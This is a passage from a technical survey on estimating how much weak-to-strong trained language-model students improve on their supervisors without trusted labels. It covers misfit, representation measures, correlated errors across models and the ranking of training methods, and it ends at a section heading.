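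The misfit was consistently larger than the gain, so using it as an estimate would have overstated the improvement. One reason was again realisability, since even students trained on trusted labels made errors. When the researchers measured every model's loss against the predictions of the best such student instead of the truth, gain and misfit matched more closely.

The theorem also guarantees nothing about accuracy. A student can reduce its cross-entropy by becoming less confident in its wrong answers, without correcting any of them. In practice, on three of the four text datasets, accuracy never fell as misfit rose.

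### Comparing what the two models can represent

A team can calculate misfit only after training the student. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) proposes a measure of how much the student could learn that the supervisor could not. A team can calculate this one before training, from the two models' internal representations of the same unlabelled inputs.

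A low value is better, even though that may sound like a measure of potential improvement. When a supervisor cannot express some pattern in the true labels, its weak labels lack that pattern. A student that could have learned the pattern learns the supervisor's mistake instead, while a student that cannot express the mistake doesn't copy it.

For each model, the calculation starts with the directions in which its representations of the n inputs vary most. A table K then records how similar each pair of inputs looks to the model along those directions. From K comes a matrix

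P = (K/n)(K/n + βI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged, and β reflects how strongly training holds the model back from fitting fine detail. P acts as a filter on any list of n labels. If a pattern has strength λ in K/n, the filter multiplies it by λ/(λ + β). With β = 0.1, a pattern of strength 0.9 keeps 90% of its size, while a pattern of strength 0.01 keeps only 9%.

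Let P_w be the supervisor's filter and P_s the student's. I − P_w keeps what the supervisor cannot express, and P_s(I − P_w) keeps the part of this that the student can. For models that learn only a linear final layer, Xue and colleagues prove that, with y as the list of true labels,

average squared gap between student and ceiling ≈ ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n

The ceiling is the same student trained on trusted labels. The student's gap from this ceiling depends on the labels y, which are unknown, so the paper bounds it using the norm ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖, the largest factor by which the combined filter could multiply any list of labels. Apart from a small error, the gap is at most the square of this norm times the average squared label. The measure is therefore a worst case over every task that could be defined on those inputs.

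Misfit has to be measured on fresh inputs, as one of their examples shows. The supervisor receives a noisy version of the true value and has an error of 0.4. The student receives the true value without noise, along with many irrelevant features, which it uses to memorise the weak labels. Its misfit on the training inputs is therefore almost zero, but its error on new inputs is only 0.16, because the memorised noise has no effect there. Its misfit on new inputs is 0.24, which is exactly its gain over the supervisor (0.4 − 0.16).

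Xue and colleagues tested the norm in three experiments:

| Supervisors | Student | Tasks | What the student trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 small transformers | MolBERT | ESOL, FreeSolv and Lipop | Final layer |
| 22 text-embedding models | NV-Embed-v2 | Two sets of moral judgements | Final layer |
| 28 small language models | Qwen-7B | Science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension | Whole model |

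In all eight datasets, a lower norm went with a lower student error, and the paper describes the rank correlations as strong. In the first experiment, the norm also predicted student error more precisely than the supervisor's size did. Some supervisors of width 64 trained better students than some of width 128, probably because they were pretrained for longer. Among the smaller language models of the third experiment, size was a poor predictor of the student's error, but the norm still tracked it.

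The norm depends on two hyperparameters per model, β and α, where α sets how much a direction must vary to count. All the supervisors in an experiment share one pair of values and the student has its own, so there are four values to choose. In the first experiment, all four were 0.1 on every dataset. In the second, the supervisors' values differed from the student's, but the same four were used for both datasets.

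In the third experiment, Xue and colleagues tried many combinations on each dataset (98 if they covered the whole range) and reported the best result. Finding the best combination requires the students' true errors, so a team without trusted labels could not repeat this step. The worst combination still gave a rank correlation of about 0.6 on all three datasets, so a team that picked values blindly from the same range could have expected at least that. The choice mattered more in the second experiment, where most combinations gave a clearly positive correlation but some did not.

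Each experiment varied the supervisor and kept the student fixed, so the results support using the norm to choose a supervisor for a given student, not to choose between students. Comparing students by the norm could be badly misleading, because it concerns each student's distance from its own ceiling. A student that cannot represent anything useful has a P_s of zero and gets a perfect score of zero, because it already performs at its ceiling, however low that is.

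A team also can't use the norm to compare two ways of training the same student unless they differ in β. And the team needs access to the supervisor's internal representations, which it won't have if the supervisor is a person.

### Two worlds with the same misfit

Li and Cai show that the problem with realisability is not specific to misfit. Their example, the same one in which the best weights for two supervisors were unknowable, uses three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. Two supervisors give these weak labels:

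- Supervisor 1: 2u + z + v
- Supervisor 2: −2u + z − v

The student has access to u and z but not v. With unlimited training data, it learns everything in the weak labels except the part that depends on v, so it predicts 2u + z after training on supervisor 1's labels and −2u + z after training on supervisor 2's.

The true value is u/2 + v in world A and −u/2 − v in world B. The flips are independent, so each squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients left after subtracting the truth. In world A, for example, supervisor 1 is off by 1.5u + z, so its squared error is 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. Its student is off by 1.5u + z − v, so its squared error is 4.25.

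| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Error of its student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain | −1 | 3 |
| Supervisor 2's error | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Error of its student | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Gain | 3 | −1 |
| Misfit of either student | 1 | 1 |

A team with only supervisor 1 has to decide whether to switch to the student. The supervisor is better in world A and the student is better in world B. The inputs, weak labels and predictions are the same in both, so any rule that doesn't use trusted labels will choose wrongly at least half the time in one of the worlds, even if the team trains more students.

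The table also shows that the student with the largest gain isn't necessarily the best. In world A, supervisor 2's student has a gain of 3 but an error of 8.25, nearly twice that of supervisor 1's student, whose gain is negative. Supervisor 2's student improved more only because its supervisor was much worse.

### What would close the gap

For a student like this one, which makes the best linear fit to the weak labels, Li and Cai's results give the gain exactly:

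gain = misfit − 2 × avg(true value × dropped part)

The dropped part is the weak label minus the student's prediction, which is v for supervisor 1. Its average product with the true value is 1 in world A and −1 in world B, so the gain is 1 − 2 = −1 in world A and 1 + 2 = 3 in world B. The team can observe everything in the formula except this average product.

Realisability makes that number zero, and the gain then equals the misfit. A weaker assumption can be enough. If the team knows a limit on the ceiling's error, the gain must lie between

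misfit − 2√(misfit × ceiling's error) and misfit + 2√(misfit × ceiling's error)

In the example, the misfit and the ceiling's error are both 1, so the range runs from −1 to 3. The two worlds lie at its ends. The student is certain to beat its supervisor if its misfit is more than four times the ceiling's error. A team might be able to guess the ceiling's error from similar tasks with trusted labels.

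Knowing exactly how the supervisor learned from the truth can also help. For example, if the supervisor was fitted to the truth by least squares on known features, its labels reveal the part of the truth that those features can express. This determines every gain, provided the students' predictions contain nothing from the part of the truth that all the supervisors missed. Li and Cai call this knowledge an idealisation, and it is hard to imagine having it for a human supervisor.

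Even under realisability, when all the gains are known, the best weights for combining several supervisors' labels can remain unknown. With at least three supervisors, assuming unrelated errors determines these weights except for one number, which cannot be determined from unlabelled data. The assumption must concern what the student learns, so each supervisor's error has to be uncorrelated with the predictions of students trained by the others. This assumption doesn't determine the gains.

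With trusted labels for a random sample, a team can estimate the missing average directly, without such assumptions. In one of Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 to 110 trusted labels were enough to decide whether each gain was positive, with a 10% chance of any mistake. This was true for both 2 and 256 decisions when they all depended on the same missing average. When each depended on a different one, the number of labels needed rose from 175 for 2 decisions to 749 for 256. These figures depend on the noise and the size of the gains in the simulated data, and the theory covers only squared error and students that learn linearly from their labels.

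## How strongly the errors of supervisors and students are correlated

Estimates based on agreement work best when models make unrelated mistakes, and the examples so far assumed how many mistakes a student and its supervisor share. Researchers with trusted labels measured this overlap in 12 pairs of models and found that students repeated roughly 60% of their supervisors' mistakes. Language models that never trained on each other's answers also share many mistakes, and more accurate models tend to share more.

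### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate models often agree even if their errors are independent. If two such models are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, they agree on 82%, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. To find shared errors, we have to subtract the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

Error consistency, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, does this:

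error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. "Expected" is what that share would be if the models' errors were independent, acc₁ × acc₂ + (1 − acc₁)(1 − acc₂), where acc₁ and acc₂ are the models' accuracies. The result is 0 for models with independent errors and 1 for models that are wrong on exactly the same questions.

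In the earlier panel, the supervisor was 70% accurate, each student was 80% accurate, and a student and the supervisor agreed on 82% of questions. If their errors were independent, the expected share would be 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62, so the error consistency is (0.82 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62) = 0.53. The numerator is twice the covariance that made the three-classifier formula's estimate wrong.

On yes-or-no questions, the observed part is the agreement rate, so it can be measured without labels. The expected part depends on both accuracies, which the team is trying to estimate. The three-classifier formula gave accuracies of 94% and 87% for this panel. With those figures the expected share is also 82%, so the error consistency is 0. A team therefore can't use the formula's estimates to check whether the errors are independent.

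Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adapt the measure to questions with several options and to models that give probabilities. Error consistency counts two wrong models as similar even if they choose different wrong options. It also treats probabilities of 49% and 51% as opposite answers. Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) uses the same formula with new definitions:

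observed = average over questions of the sum over options of p₁(option) × p₂(option)

expected = p̄₁ × p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

Here p̄ is the average probability that a model gives to the right option. Again, only the expected part needs trusted labels.

CAPA also depends on how confident the models are. Two identical students that are right on 75% of yes-or-no questions have a CAPA of 1 if they are certain of every answer. If they instead assign 80% probability to each answer they choose, the observed part is 0.68, the expected part is 0.545 and CAPA is only 0.30, although their mistakes are still identical. Error consistency is therefore safer for comparing students whose training changed their confidence, for example through the auxiliary confidence loss. Goel and colleagues also found that using the probabilities added little on yes-or-no tasks.

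### Mistakes that students share with their supervisors

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisor less often on questions it got wrong, even though they had more capacity to reproduce its mistakes and trained without early stopping. In reward modelling, larger students also agreed with the supervisor less often overall. Burns and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on limited data may not be enough to teach a pretrained model the errors of a smaller one.

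However, these figures are not adjusted for the student's accuracy. A student whose errors are independent of the supervisor's will repeat 30% of the supervisor's mistakes if it is 70% accurate, but 15% if it is 85% accurate. Larger students were usually more accurate, so some of the decline would have occurred even if error consistency had stayed the same.

Goel and colleagues provide enough detail for a rough adjustment. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained all 12 combinations on 15 of the language tasks from Burns and colleagues, using the confidence loss. On average, the supervisors were 79.2% accurate, the students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%. The table shows the students' accuracy on four groups of test questions.

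| | Ceiling model right | Ceiling model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 97% | 42% |
| Supervisor wrong | 72% | 12% |

When the supervisor was wrong, the student repeated the mistake 28% of the time if the ceiling model was right, and 88% of the time if the ceiling model was also wrong. If we treat these averages as coming from a single dataset, students repeated about 60% of their supervisors' mistakes, compared with about 18% if their errors had been independent. The error consistency comes out a little below 0.6, so the made-up panel, with an error consistency of 0.53, was fairly realistic.

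Much of this overlap may come from the questions themselves rather than from imitation. About three quarters of the shared mistakes were on questions that the ceiling model also got wrong, although it never saw the weak labels. These questions may be hard for all the models, or their official answers may be wrong. The other quarter is more likely to be imitation, but some of it is probably chance, since retraining a model on a different half of the data changed about a tenth of its predictions.

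Both kinds of shared mistake distort accuracy estimates based on agreement, but they need different remedies. A better supervisor would give the student fewer mistakes to imitate, but wouldn't remove those that the student's base model would make even if it were trained on trusted labels.

The overlap also depends on whether the students trained on the questions used to measure it. Where the ceiling model was right, the students repeated 44% of the supervisor's mistakes on questions they had trained on and 28% on new questions. Measuring overlap on the training data would therefore overestimate how much the student imitates its supervisor on new questions.

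Goel and colleagues also calculated CAPA between each supervisor and its student before the student saw any weak labels, and compared it with the later rise in the student's accuracy. The correlation was −0.85, so students tended to gain more when the two models' errors were less similar.

The correlation weakened to −0.35 once the researchers accounted for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student. Similarity varied more between tasks than between supervisor-student pairs on the same task, so the result is better evidence about which tasks suit weak supervision than about which supervisor to choose. The researchers also dropped three weaker supervisors whose labels sometimes lowered the student's accuracy, so the pattern may not extend to very poor supervisors.

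### Mistakes that unrelated models share

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They used the published answers of 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on a HuggingFace leaderboard. They then used a regression to estimate how this agreement varied with the models' characteristics.

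| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 33% | 13% |
| Increase for models from the same company | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Increase for models with the same architecture | no data | 7.6 points |
| Increase if both models' accuracy is one standard deviation above average | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |

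On Helm, high accuracy raised agreement far more than a shared developer did. Models from different developers can also make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA in 130 models, comparing only models of similar accuracy from different developers. They also found that similarity rose only slightly with question difficulty, so little of the trend comes from accurate models making their remaining mistakes on hard questions.

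*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested the role of difficulty more directly, using questions with labels from 100 people each. On one dataset, a majority vote of nine language models fell 22 points short of the accuracy expected from independent voters. Difficulty, measured by how much the people disagreed, explained only 7% of this shortfall, or 13.5% when the questions were divided into finer groups. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The Dawid–Skene method and accuracy-weighted voting recovered at most 11% of the shortfall across four datasets, even with access to the right answers.

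Models also share errors in a specialised field, Colombian law. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 questions with four options each. On average, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The paper gives no chance baseline for this figure, so the voting result is easier to interpret. The models' average accuracy was 75%. If 15 models with that accuracy made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. The actual vote was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best model at 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote did not always match that model's answer.

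A high correlation between forecasting errors is weaker evidence. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 questions about events whose outcomes were known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. But subtracting the same outcome from both forecasts creates a correlation by itself. If half the events happened and two forecasters gave unrelated random probabilities with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86. A clearer sign of a shared error is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average.

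### When agreement indicates a correct answer

Even with shared errors, agreement could help identify correct answers. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from the GPT-4.1 family. The participants asked a model each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers.

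Ding measured self-consistency, the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common one, and checked whether that answer was right. The table's middle columns show how often self-consistency reached 80% on GPQA and how often the most common answer was wrong when it did.

| Model | GPQA: at least 80% consistent | GPQA: wrong when this consistent | Rank correlation with correctness, GPQA | Rank correlation with correctness, AIME |
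|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 28% | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 0.20 | 0.31 |

Self-consistency was a better guide to correctness on AIME, where many wrong answers are possible, and for the mid-sized model. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent on GPQA, but nearly half of its highly consistent answers were wrong. Self-consistency still helped save compute, since a rule that stopped sampling once the answers agreed used 60% fewer samples with the same error rate.

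Some of the consistency came from the order of the options. In a test with 48 GPQA questions, shuffling the options lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 50% to 29%, though the confidence intervals overlapped. After the shuffle, its most common answer had the same content as before for only 35% of the questions.

Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Claude Haiku 4.5 on 10 of the 15 questions that both got wrong, as Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of 14, and as Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12. The models' preferences for particular answer letters would alone produce matches only 27% to 38% of the time. All three samples are small, and the Opus result could be chance, but agreement between models from different companies clearly doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct.

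Repeated answers can agree strongly without influencing one another. If a model gives the same wrong option on 80% of attempts, 50 independent attempts will almost always produce a wrong majority. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this explains the agreement behind wrong majorities in Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. They used some runs to estimate how often the model gives each answer to a question, then simulated independent answers for the other runs. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. In new experiments with five open-weight models, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement.

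Drawing more samples identifies a model's most likely answer more reliably, which helps only if that answer is right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that majority voting hurt performance on 57% of the GPQA problems for one family of small models and on 66% for another.

### How shared errors bias each estimate

Shared errors usually make a student look more accurate than it is, but the conditions differ between estimators.

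| Estimator | Effect of shared errors |
|---|---|
| Agreement among several classifiers | Too high for models that share errors with each other |
| Disagreement between seeds | Too high if copies share more than half of their errors |
| Agreement-on-the-line | Too high if models share errors more on new data than the familiar data suggests |
| Average thresholded confidence, with weak labels | Too high if the student repeats more than half of its supervisor's errors |
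| Logical contradictions | Too high if the shared errors are consistent with one another |
| Departure from the supervisor | No direct effect on the estimated gain for yes-or-no questions |

The three-classifier formula can also underestimate accuracy. If two students share errors only with each other, their extra agreement raises the estimates for both students but lowers the estimate for the supervisor. A team could then overestimate how much the students had improved on their supervisor.

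A confidence threshold fitted to weak labels estimates the student's agreement with its supervisor. On yes-or-no questions, this differs from the student's accuracy by

agreement − student's accuracy = 2 × shared errors − supervisor's errors

where both kinds of error are shares of all questions. With the averages from Goel and colleagues, the estimate would be about 4 points too high.

Shared errors do not themselves bias an estimate of the student's gain based on its departure from the supervisor, because a question that both models get wrong adds nothing to either quantity. But a team also needs the supervisor's accuracy to turn the gain into an accuracy, and if it estimates the supervisor's accuracy from agreement, shared errors can still bias the result. For numerical predictions, the relationship between the two models' errors does matter. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman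 Bias-Variance Decomposition* points out that analyses of misfit typically ignore the dependence that training creates between them.

### Using different seeds, base models or supervisors

It is easy to train copies of a model with different random seeds, but the copies can still share most of their errors, as Zhou and colleagues' language models did on three of five tasks. Randomising the output head can make the copies differ more, but they still share the same base model and labels.

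Errors are less correlated when answers come from different base models. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, had 15 open-weight models estimate quantities that people can only guess roughly. Across 529 questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%, whereas averaging unbiased, independent answers would have reduced it by about three quarters. Combining answers from different models of similar accuracy gave errors 6.6% lower than combining answers from a single model, but no mixture did better than the most accurate model.

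Choosing models from different families may not be enough to reduce the correlation between their errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference in error correlation between models of the same family and models of different families. In the Colombian law test, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were more like Gemini 3.1 Pro's than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. A team would do better to measure the overlap in errors on similar questions with trusted labels than to infer it from the models' names.

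Using several supervisors can expose mistakes that only one of them makes. But if all the supervisors make the same mistake, it cancels out of every comparison between their labels, as Li and Cai show. They also prove that the overlap between supervisors' errors doesn't determine the overlap between their students' errors. A student learns only part of its supervisor's error, so two supervisors with very different mistakes can produce students with similar ones, and the reverse. A team should therefore measure the overlap between the students' errors.

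Figures for error overlap between unrelated models may be misleading for a student and its supervisor. Kim and colleagues found the most overlap between pairs of accurate models, but a supervisor is deliberately less capable than its student. This gap in capability should reduce the overlap in their errors, while training the student on the supervisor's labels should increase it.

The format of the questions also matters. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, they underestimated the accuracy of more accurate models. In the weak-to-strong experiment of Goel and colleagues, the students were also more accurate than their supervisors, but grading them against the supervisors' answers would have overestimated their accuracy by about 4 points. One reason for the difference is that two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, while wrong answers to a multiple-choice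 question may not.

Two students of the same supervisor usually have the same base model, similar accuracy and the same weak labels, all of which tend to make their errors overlap more. The error correlations between unrelated models are therefore probably closer to a lower limit for such a pair than to a typical value.

There is little evidence on how strongly students' errors correlate with those of human supervisors. Spiro compared the average forecasting biases of language models and people across five topics. The correlation was 0.87 for questions resolved before ChatGPT's release but −0.28 for the 60 questions resolved later. Five topics are too few to tell whether models inherit human misconceptions from their training text. If they do, a student could share its human supervisor's mistakes before it is trained on any weak labels.

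## Whether the estimates rank weak-to-strong methods correctly

A team that only wants to pick its best student can use a biased estimator if the bias is the same for every student. But shared errors raise the estimates most for students that imitate the supervisor closely, and weak-to-strong methods differ mainly in how much imitation they allow. No published experiment appears to have checked a label-free ranking of these methods against trusted labels. The closest evidence is from image classifiers, where label-free scores were moderately good at ranking models trained with the same method but poor at choosing between methods.

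### Which biases cancel

The formula for a student's agreement with its supervisor on yes-or-no questions includes the supervisor's error rate, which drops out when we compare two students of the same supervisor:

difference in agreement = difference in accuracy + 2 × difference in shared errors

In the earlier example of two students with the same supervisor, B was 5 points less accurate than A, but its rate of shared errors with the supervisor was 6 points higher. B's agreement with the supervisor was therefore 7 points higher than A's (−5 + 2 × 6).

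Four common ways of limiting imitation also shift the estimates for reasons mostly unrelated to accuracy. The table lists expected effects, based on how the estimators work, not experimental results.

| Method | Tends to raise estimates from | Tends to lower estimates from |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | Average confidence, departure from the supervisor | Agreement with the supervisor |
| Early stopping | Departure from the supervisor | Average confidence, agreement between seeds, agreement with the supervisor |
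| Ensembling | Agreement between seeds | Average confidence |
| Label filtering | Agreement between seeds, consistency across paraphrases | Agreement with the unfiltered weak labels |

The confidence loss raises confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones, so a team that ranked students by average confidence would tend to give the loss too much weight.

Early stopping can make agreement with the supervisor rank students in the wrong order. In the simplified network of *From Linear to Nonlinear*, the early-stopped student fits every correct weak label and none of the wrong ones. If the supervisor is 75% accurate, this student agrees with it on 75% of the training examples and is right on all of them. A student that trained until it fitted every label would agree on 100% and be right on 75%. Ranking by disagreement with the supervisor puts these two in the right order, but it also gives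 a high score to a student that stopped before it had learned anything.

Ensembling averages the answers of several students. Suppose copies of a student all make the same errors on 20% of questions, and each makes further errors of its own on another 5%. Two copies disagree on 10%, so the estimated accuracy is 90%, while the true accuracy is 75%. A large ensemble removes the individual errors, which raises the true accuracy to 80%, but two such ensembles never disagree, so the estimate rises to 100%. The estimate correctly ranks the ensemble above a single copy, but it would also wrongly rank the ensemble above a method that is 85% accurate and whose copies disagree on 10% of questions.

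Average confidence has the opposite bias. If three students give "yes" probabilities of 90%, 90% and 30%, their average confidence is 83%, since the third is 70% confident in "no". An ensemble that averages their probabilities is only 70% confident. Such an ensemble's confidence can never exceed the average confidence of its members.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a label-filtering method, trains the student on its own answers to questions it probably knows, and on weak labels smoothed across similar questions for the rest. Copies of the student that learn the same self-generated answers will agree more, even where those answers are wrong. Smoothing tends to give paraphrases the same label, so the student's answers to them contradict each other less often, whether or not the label is right.

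### Two correlations and a regret

Here are five made-up configurations and two estimators.

| | True accuracy | Estimator R | Estimator S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration A | 60% | 66% | 74% |
| Configuration B | 68% | 73% | 71% |
| Configuration C | 75% | 79% | 80% |
| Configuration D | 80% | 87% | 83% |
| Configuration E | 82% | 84% | 88% |
| Spearman's coefficient | | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Kendall's coefficient | | 0.8 | 0.8 |
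| Selection regret | | 2 points | 0 points |

Spearman's coefficient compares each configuration's true rank with its estimated rank. If d is the difference between the two and n is the number of configurations, then, without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Estimator R swaps D and E, so each is one place off. The squared rank differences sum to 2, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

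Kendall's coefficient counts pairs:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Five configurations make ten pairs, and R orders nine of them correctly, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Estimator S misorders only A and B, at the bottom of the ranking. Both coefficients are the same as for R, but S ranks the best configuration first and R doesn't.

The two coefficients can be high despite a much bigger failure. Suppose an estimator ranks the worst configuration first and the rest in the correct order. With five configurations, ρ is 0 and τ is 0.2, which are low enough to show a problem. With 1,000 configurations, ρ is 0.994, but a team that chose the top-ranked configuration would still deploy the worst one.

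*Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) uses a weighted Spearman coefficient, which gives more weight to models with a high score or a high accuracy. In one of its image tasks, ranking models by their confidence gave an ordinary coefficient of 0.85 but a weighted one of only 0.25, because models with accuracies from 40% to 70% were all about equally confident.

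### Close contenders

Suppose an estimator is unbiased and its errors are independent across students, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two estimates then has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or 2.8 points. If one student is truly 1 point more accurate, the probability that its estimate is higher is Φ(1/2.8) = 64%, where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability on the normal curve. The probability is 76% for a true gap of 2 points and 96% for 5 points.

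The same estimator can look much better when the students' true accuracies vary widely. The linear correlation between estimate and accuracy is 0.97 if the accuracies are spread evenly between 60% and 90%, but 0.40 if they are spread evenly between 87% and 90%. Jiang and colleagues also found lower rank correlations for disagreement between seeds when they compared only similar networks.

Methods that compete for the same task will often have similar accuracy. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a supervisor with 1.8 billion parameters was 79% to 84% accurate on three datasets, and a student with 14 billion parameters reached 90% to 93% with trusted labels. The accuracies of all the useful methods have to fall within that gap of 10 or 11 points.

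Picking the worse of two students loses little accuracy when they are close. If they differ by 1 point and the estimate picks the worse one 36% of the time, the average loss is 0.36 points. With noise of this size, the average loss when choosing between two students is at most about half a point, whatever the gap. The loss is larger with hundreds of candidates, because the highest estimate is then often inflated by noise.

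Bias is the more serious problem. If the worse of the two students imitates its supervisor more, and this raises its estimate by 2 points relative to the other's, the estimates rank the students correctly only 36% of the time. Testing on more questions makes this worse, because it reduces the noise but not the bias.

### What weak-to-strong experiments have measured

The closest thing to a direct test is Burns and colleagues' comparison of ways to choose when to stop training the student. On the language tasks, choosing the stopping point by weak labels gave a performance gap recovered (PGR) about 10 points lower than choosing it by trusted labels, but about 5 points higher than training to the end. Ranking by agreement with the supervisor thus captured about a third of the available gain. This result covers only one crude estimator and one kind of choice.

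Xue and colleagues reported strong rank correlations for their representation measure, but they compared supervisors for a fixed student, not methods of training one. Li and Cai simulated the choice of supervisor with made-up errors. When the errors pointed equally in all directions, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70. When the errors had more structure, it fell to 0.34. They leave open whether real supervisors behave like this.

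### Evidence from domain adaptation

Researchers in unsupervised domain adaptation have had the same selection problem for years. They train a classifier on labelled images from one source, such as photographs, and adapt it to unlabelled images from another, such as sketches. There are dozens of algorithms for this, each with its own hyperparameters, and without labels for the new images researchers can't measure which result is best. A label-free score for choosing among them is called a validator. The analogy with weak supervision is imperfect because the training labels here are correct. But like weak-to-strong methods, the algorithms change models in different ways, and some of those changes affect the validators.

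The first broad test was *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021), also by Musgrave, Belongie and Lim. It used validators to choose the algorithm, hyperparameters and checkpoint together. None of the validators correlated well with accuracy, and one seemed to correlate negatively. Discarding models that did badly on the source images helped. Even so, on most tasks, choosing without labels lost much more accuracy than the best algorithms gained over the baseline.

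For the far bigger 2022 benchmark, Musgrave and colleagues trained ten algorithms with 100 hyperparameter settings each on 31 tasks, and saved a million checkpoints. For each algorithm, they used the validator with the highest weighted correlation. The checkpoints selected this way were still 1.7 to 6.3 points less accurate, on average, than those selected with labels.

Those averages exclude a task with handwritten digits on new backgrounds, which the researchers treat as an outlier. On that task, the unadapted model had 58% accuracy and one algorithm could reach 63%, but the validator that worked best for that algorithm on the other tasks chose models with 25%.

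On another dataset, the preferred validator for six of the ten algorithms was accuracy on labelled source images, and it almost always picked the unadapted model. Selecting models with labels for the target images would have found ones up to 12 points better. A team that ranked students by accuracy on easy questions could make a similar mistake if learning to answer hard questions slightly lowers a student's accuracy on easy ones.

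Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023) compared 15 validators in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*. The validators could use the source data in one experiment but not in another, and the second experiment is closer to the position of a team without trusted labels. The table gives each validator's weighted rank correlation with accuracy and the average accuracy of the models it selected.

| Validator | Correlation, with source data | Accuracy of choices | Correlation, without source data | Accuracy of choices |
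|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match between answers and clusters in the model's representation (V-measure) | 0.65 | 66.3% | 0.09 | 61.3% |
| Accuracy on source images | 0.50 | 65.6% | not available | not available |
| Confidence (low entropy) | 0.30 | 62.1% | −0.11 | 35.0% |
| Separation of clusters (Calinski–Harabasz) | −0.60 | 25.9% | −0.77 | 16.8% |
| No adaptation | | 63.5% | | 56.5% |
| Choice with labels | | 69.9% | | 64.9% |

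In both experiments, choosing the most confident model was worse than not adapting at all. The results were worst for an algorithm called AAD, whose most confident versions were right on 4.8% of images. They were chosen over the unadapted model, which was right on 56.5%.

The V-measure gave more encouraging results. Without source data, its correlation with accuracy was close to zero, but the models it chose were within 4 points of the best. A measure can therefore rank the models poorly overall and still put a good one at the top.

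In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) compared rankings within one method with rankings across methods, which is the comparison that matters most here. They trained over 80,000 models with ten algorithms to recognise diseases in medical images, and tested 13 validators on 11 changes of hospital, patient group or type of scan.

Among models trained with the same algorithm, validators' scores correlated moderately with accuracy on average, but the correlation varied unpredictably. On the same pair of retinal imaging techniques, one validator had a rank correlation with accuracy of 0.88 for one algorithm's models and −0.42 for another's. Across algorithms, most correlations were weak or negative. One validator's correlation fell from 0.57 within an algorithm to −0.04 when the researchers pooled models from different algorithms.

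Part of that fall may be an artefact, because the pooled set contained only the ten highest-scoring models from each algorithm, and a narrower range lowers a correlation by itself, as in the calculation above. The regret doesn't have this problem, because the validators chose from all the models. On average, the best validator's choice was 6.4 points less accurate than the best model. The figure would be higher for a hospital without labels, because the researchers used labels to identify the best validator for each task.

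### Choosing the model closest to the consensus

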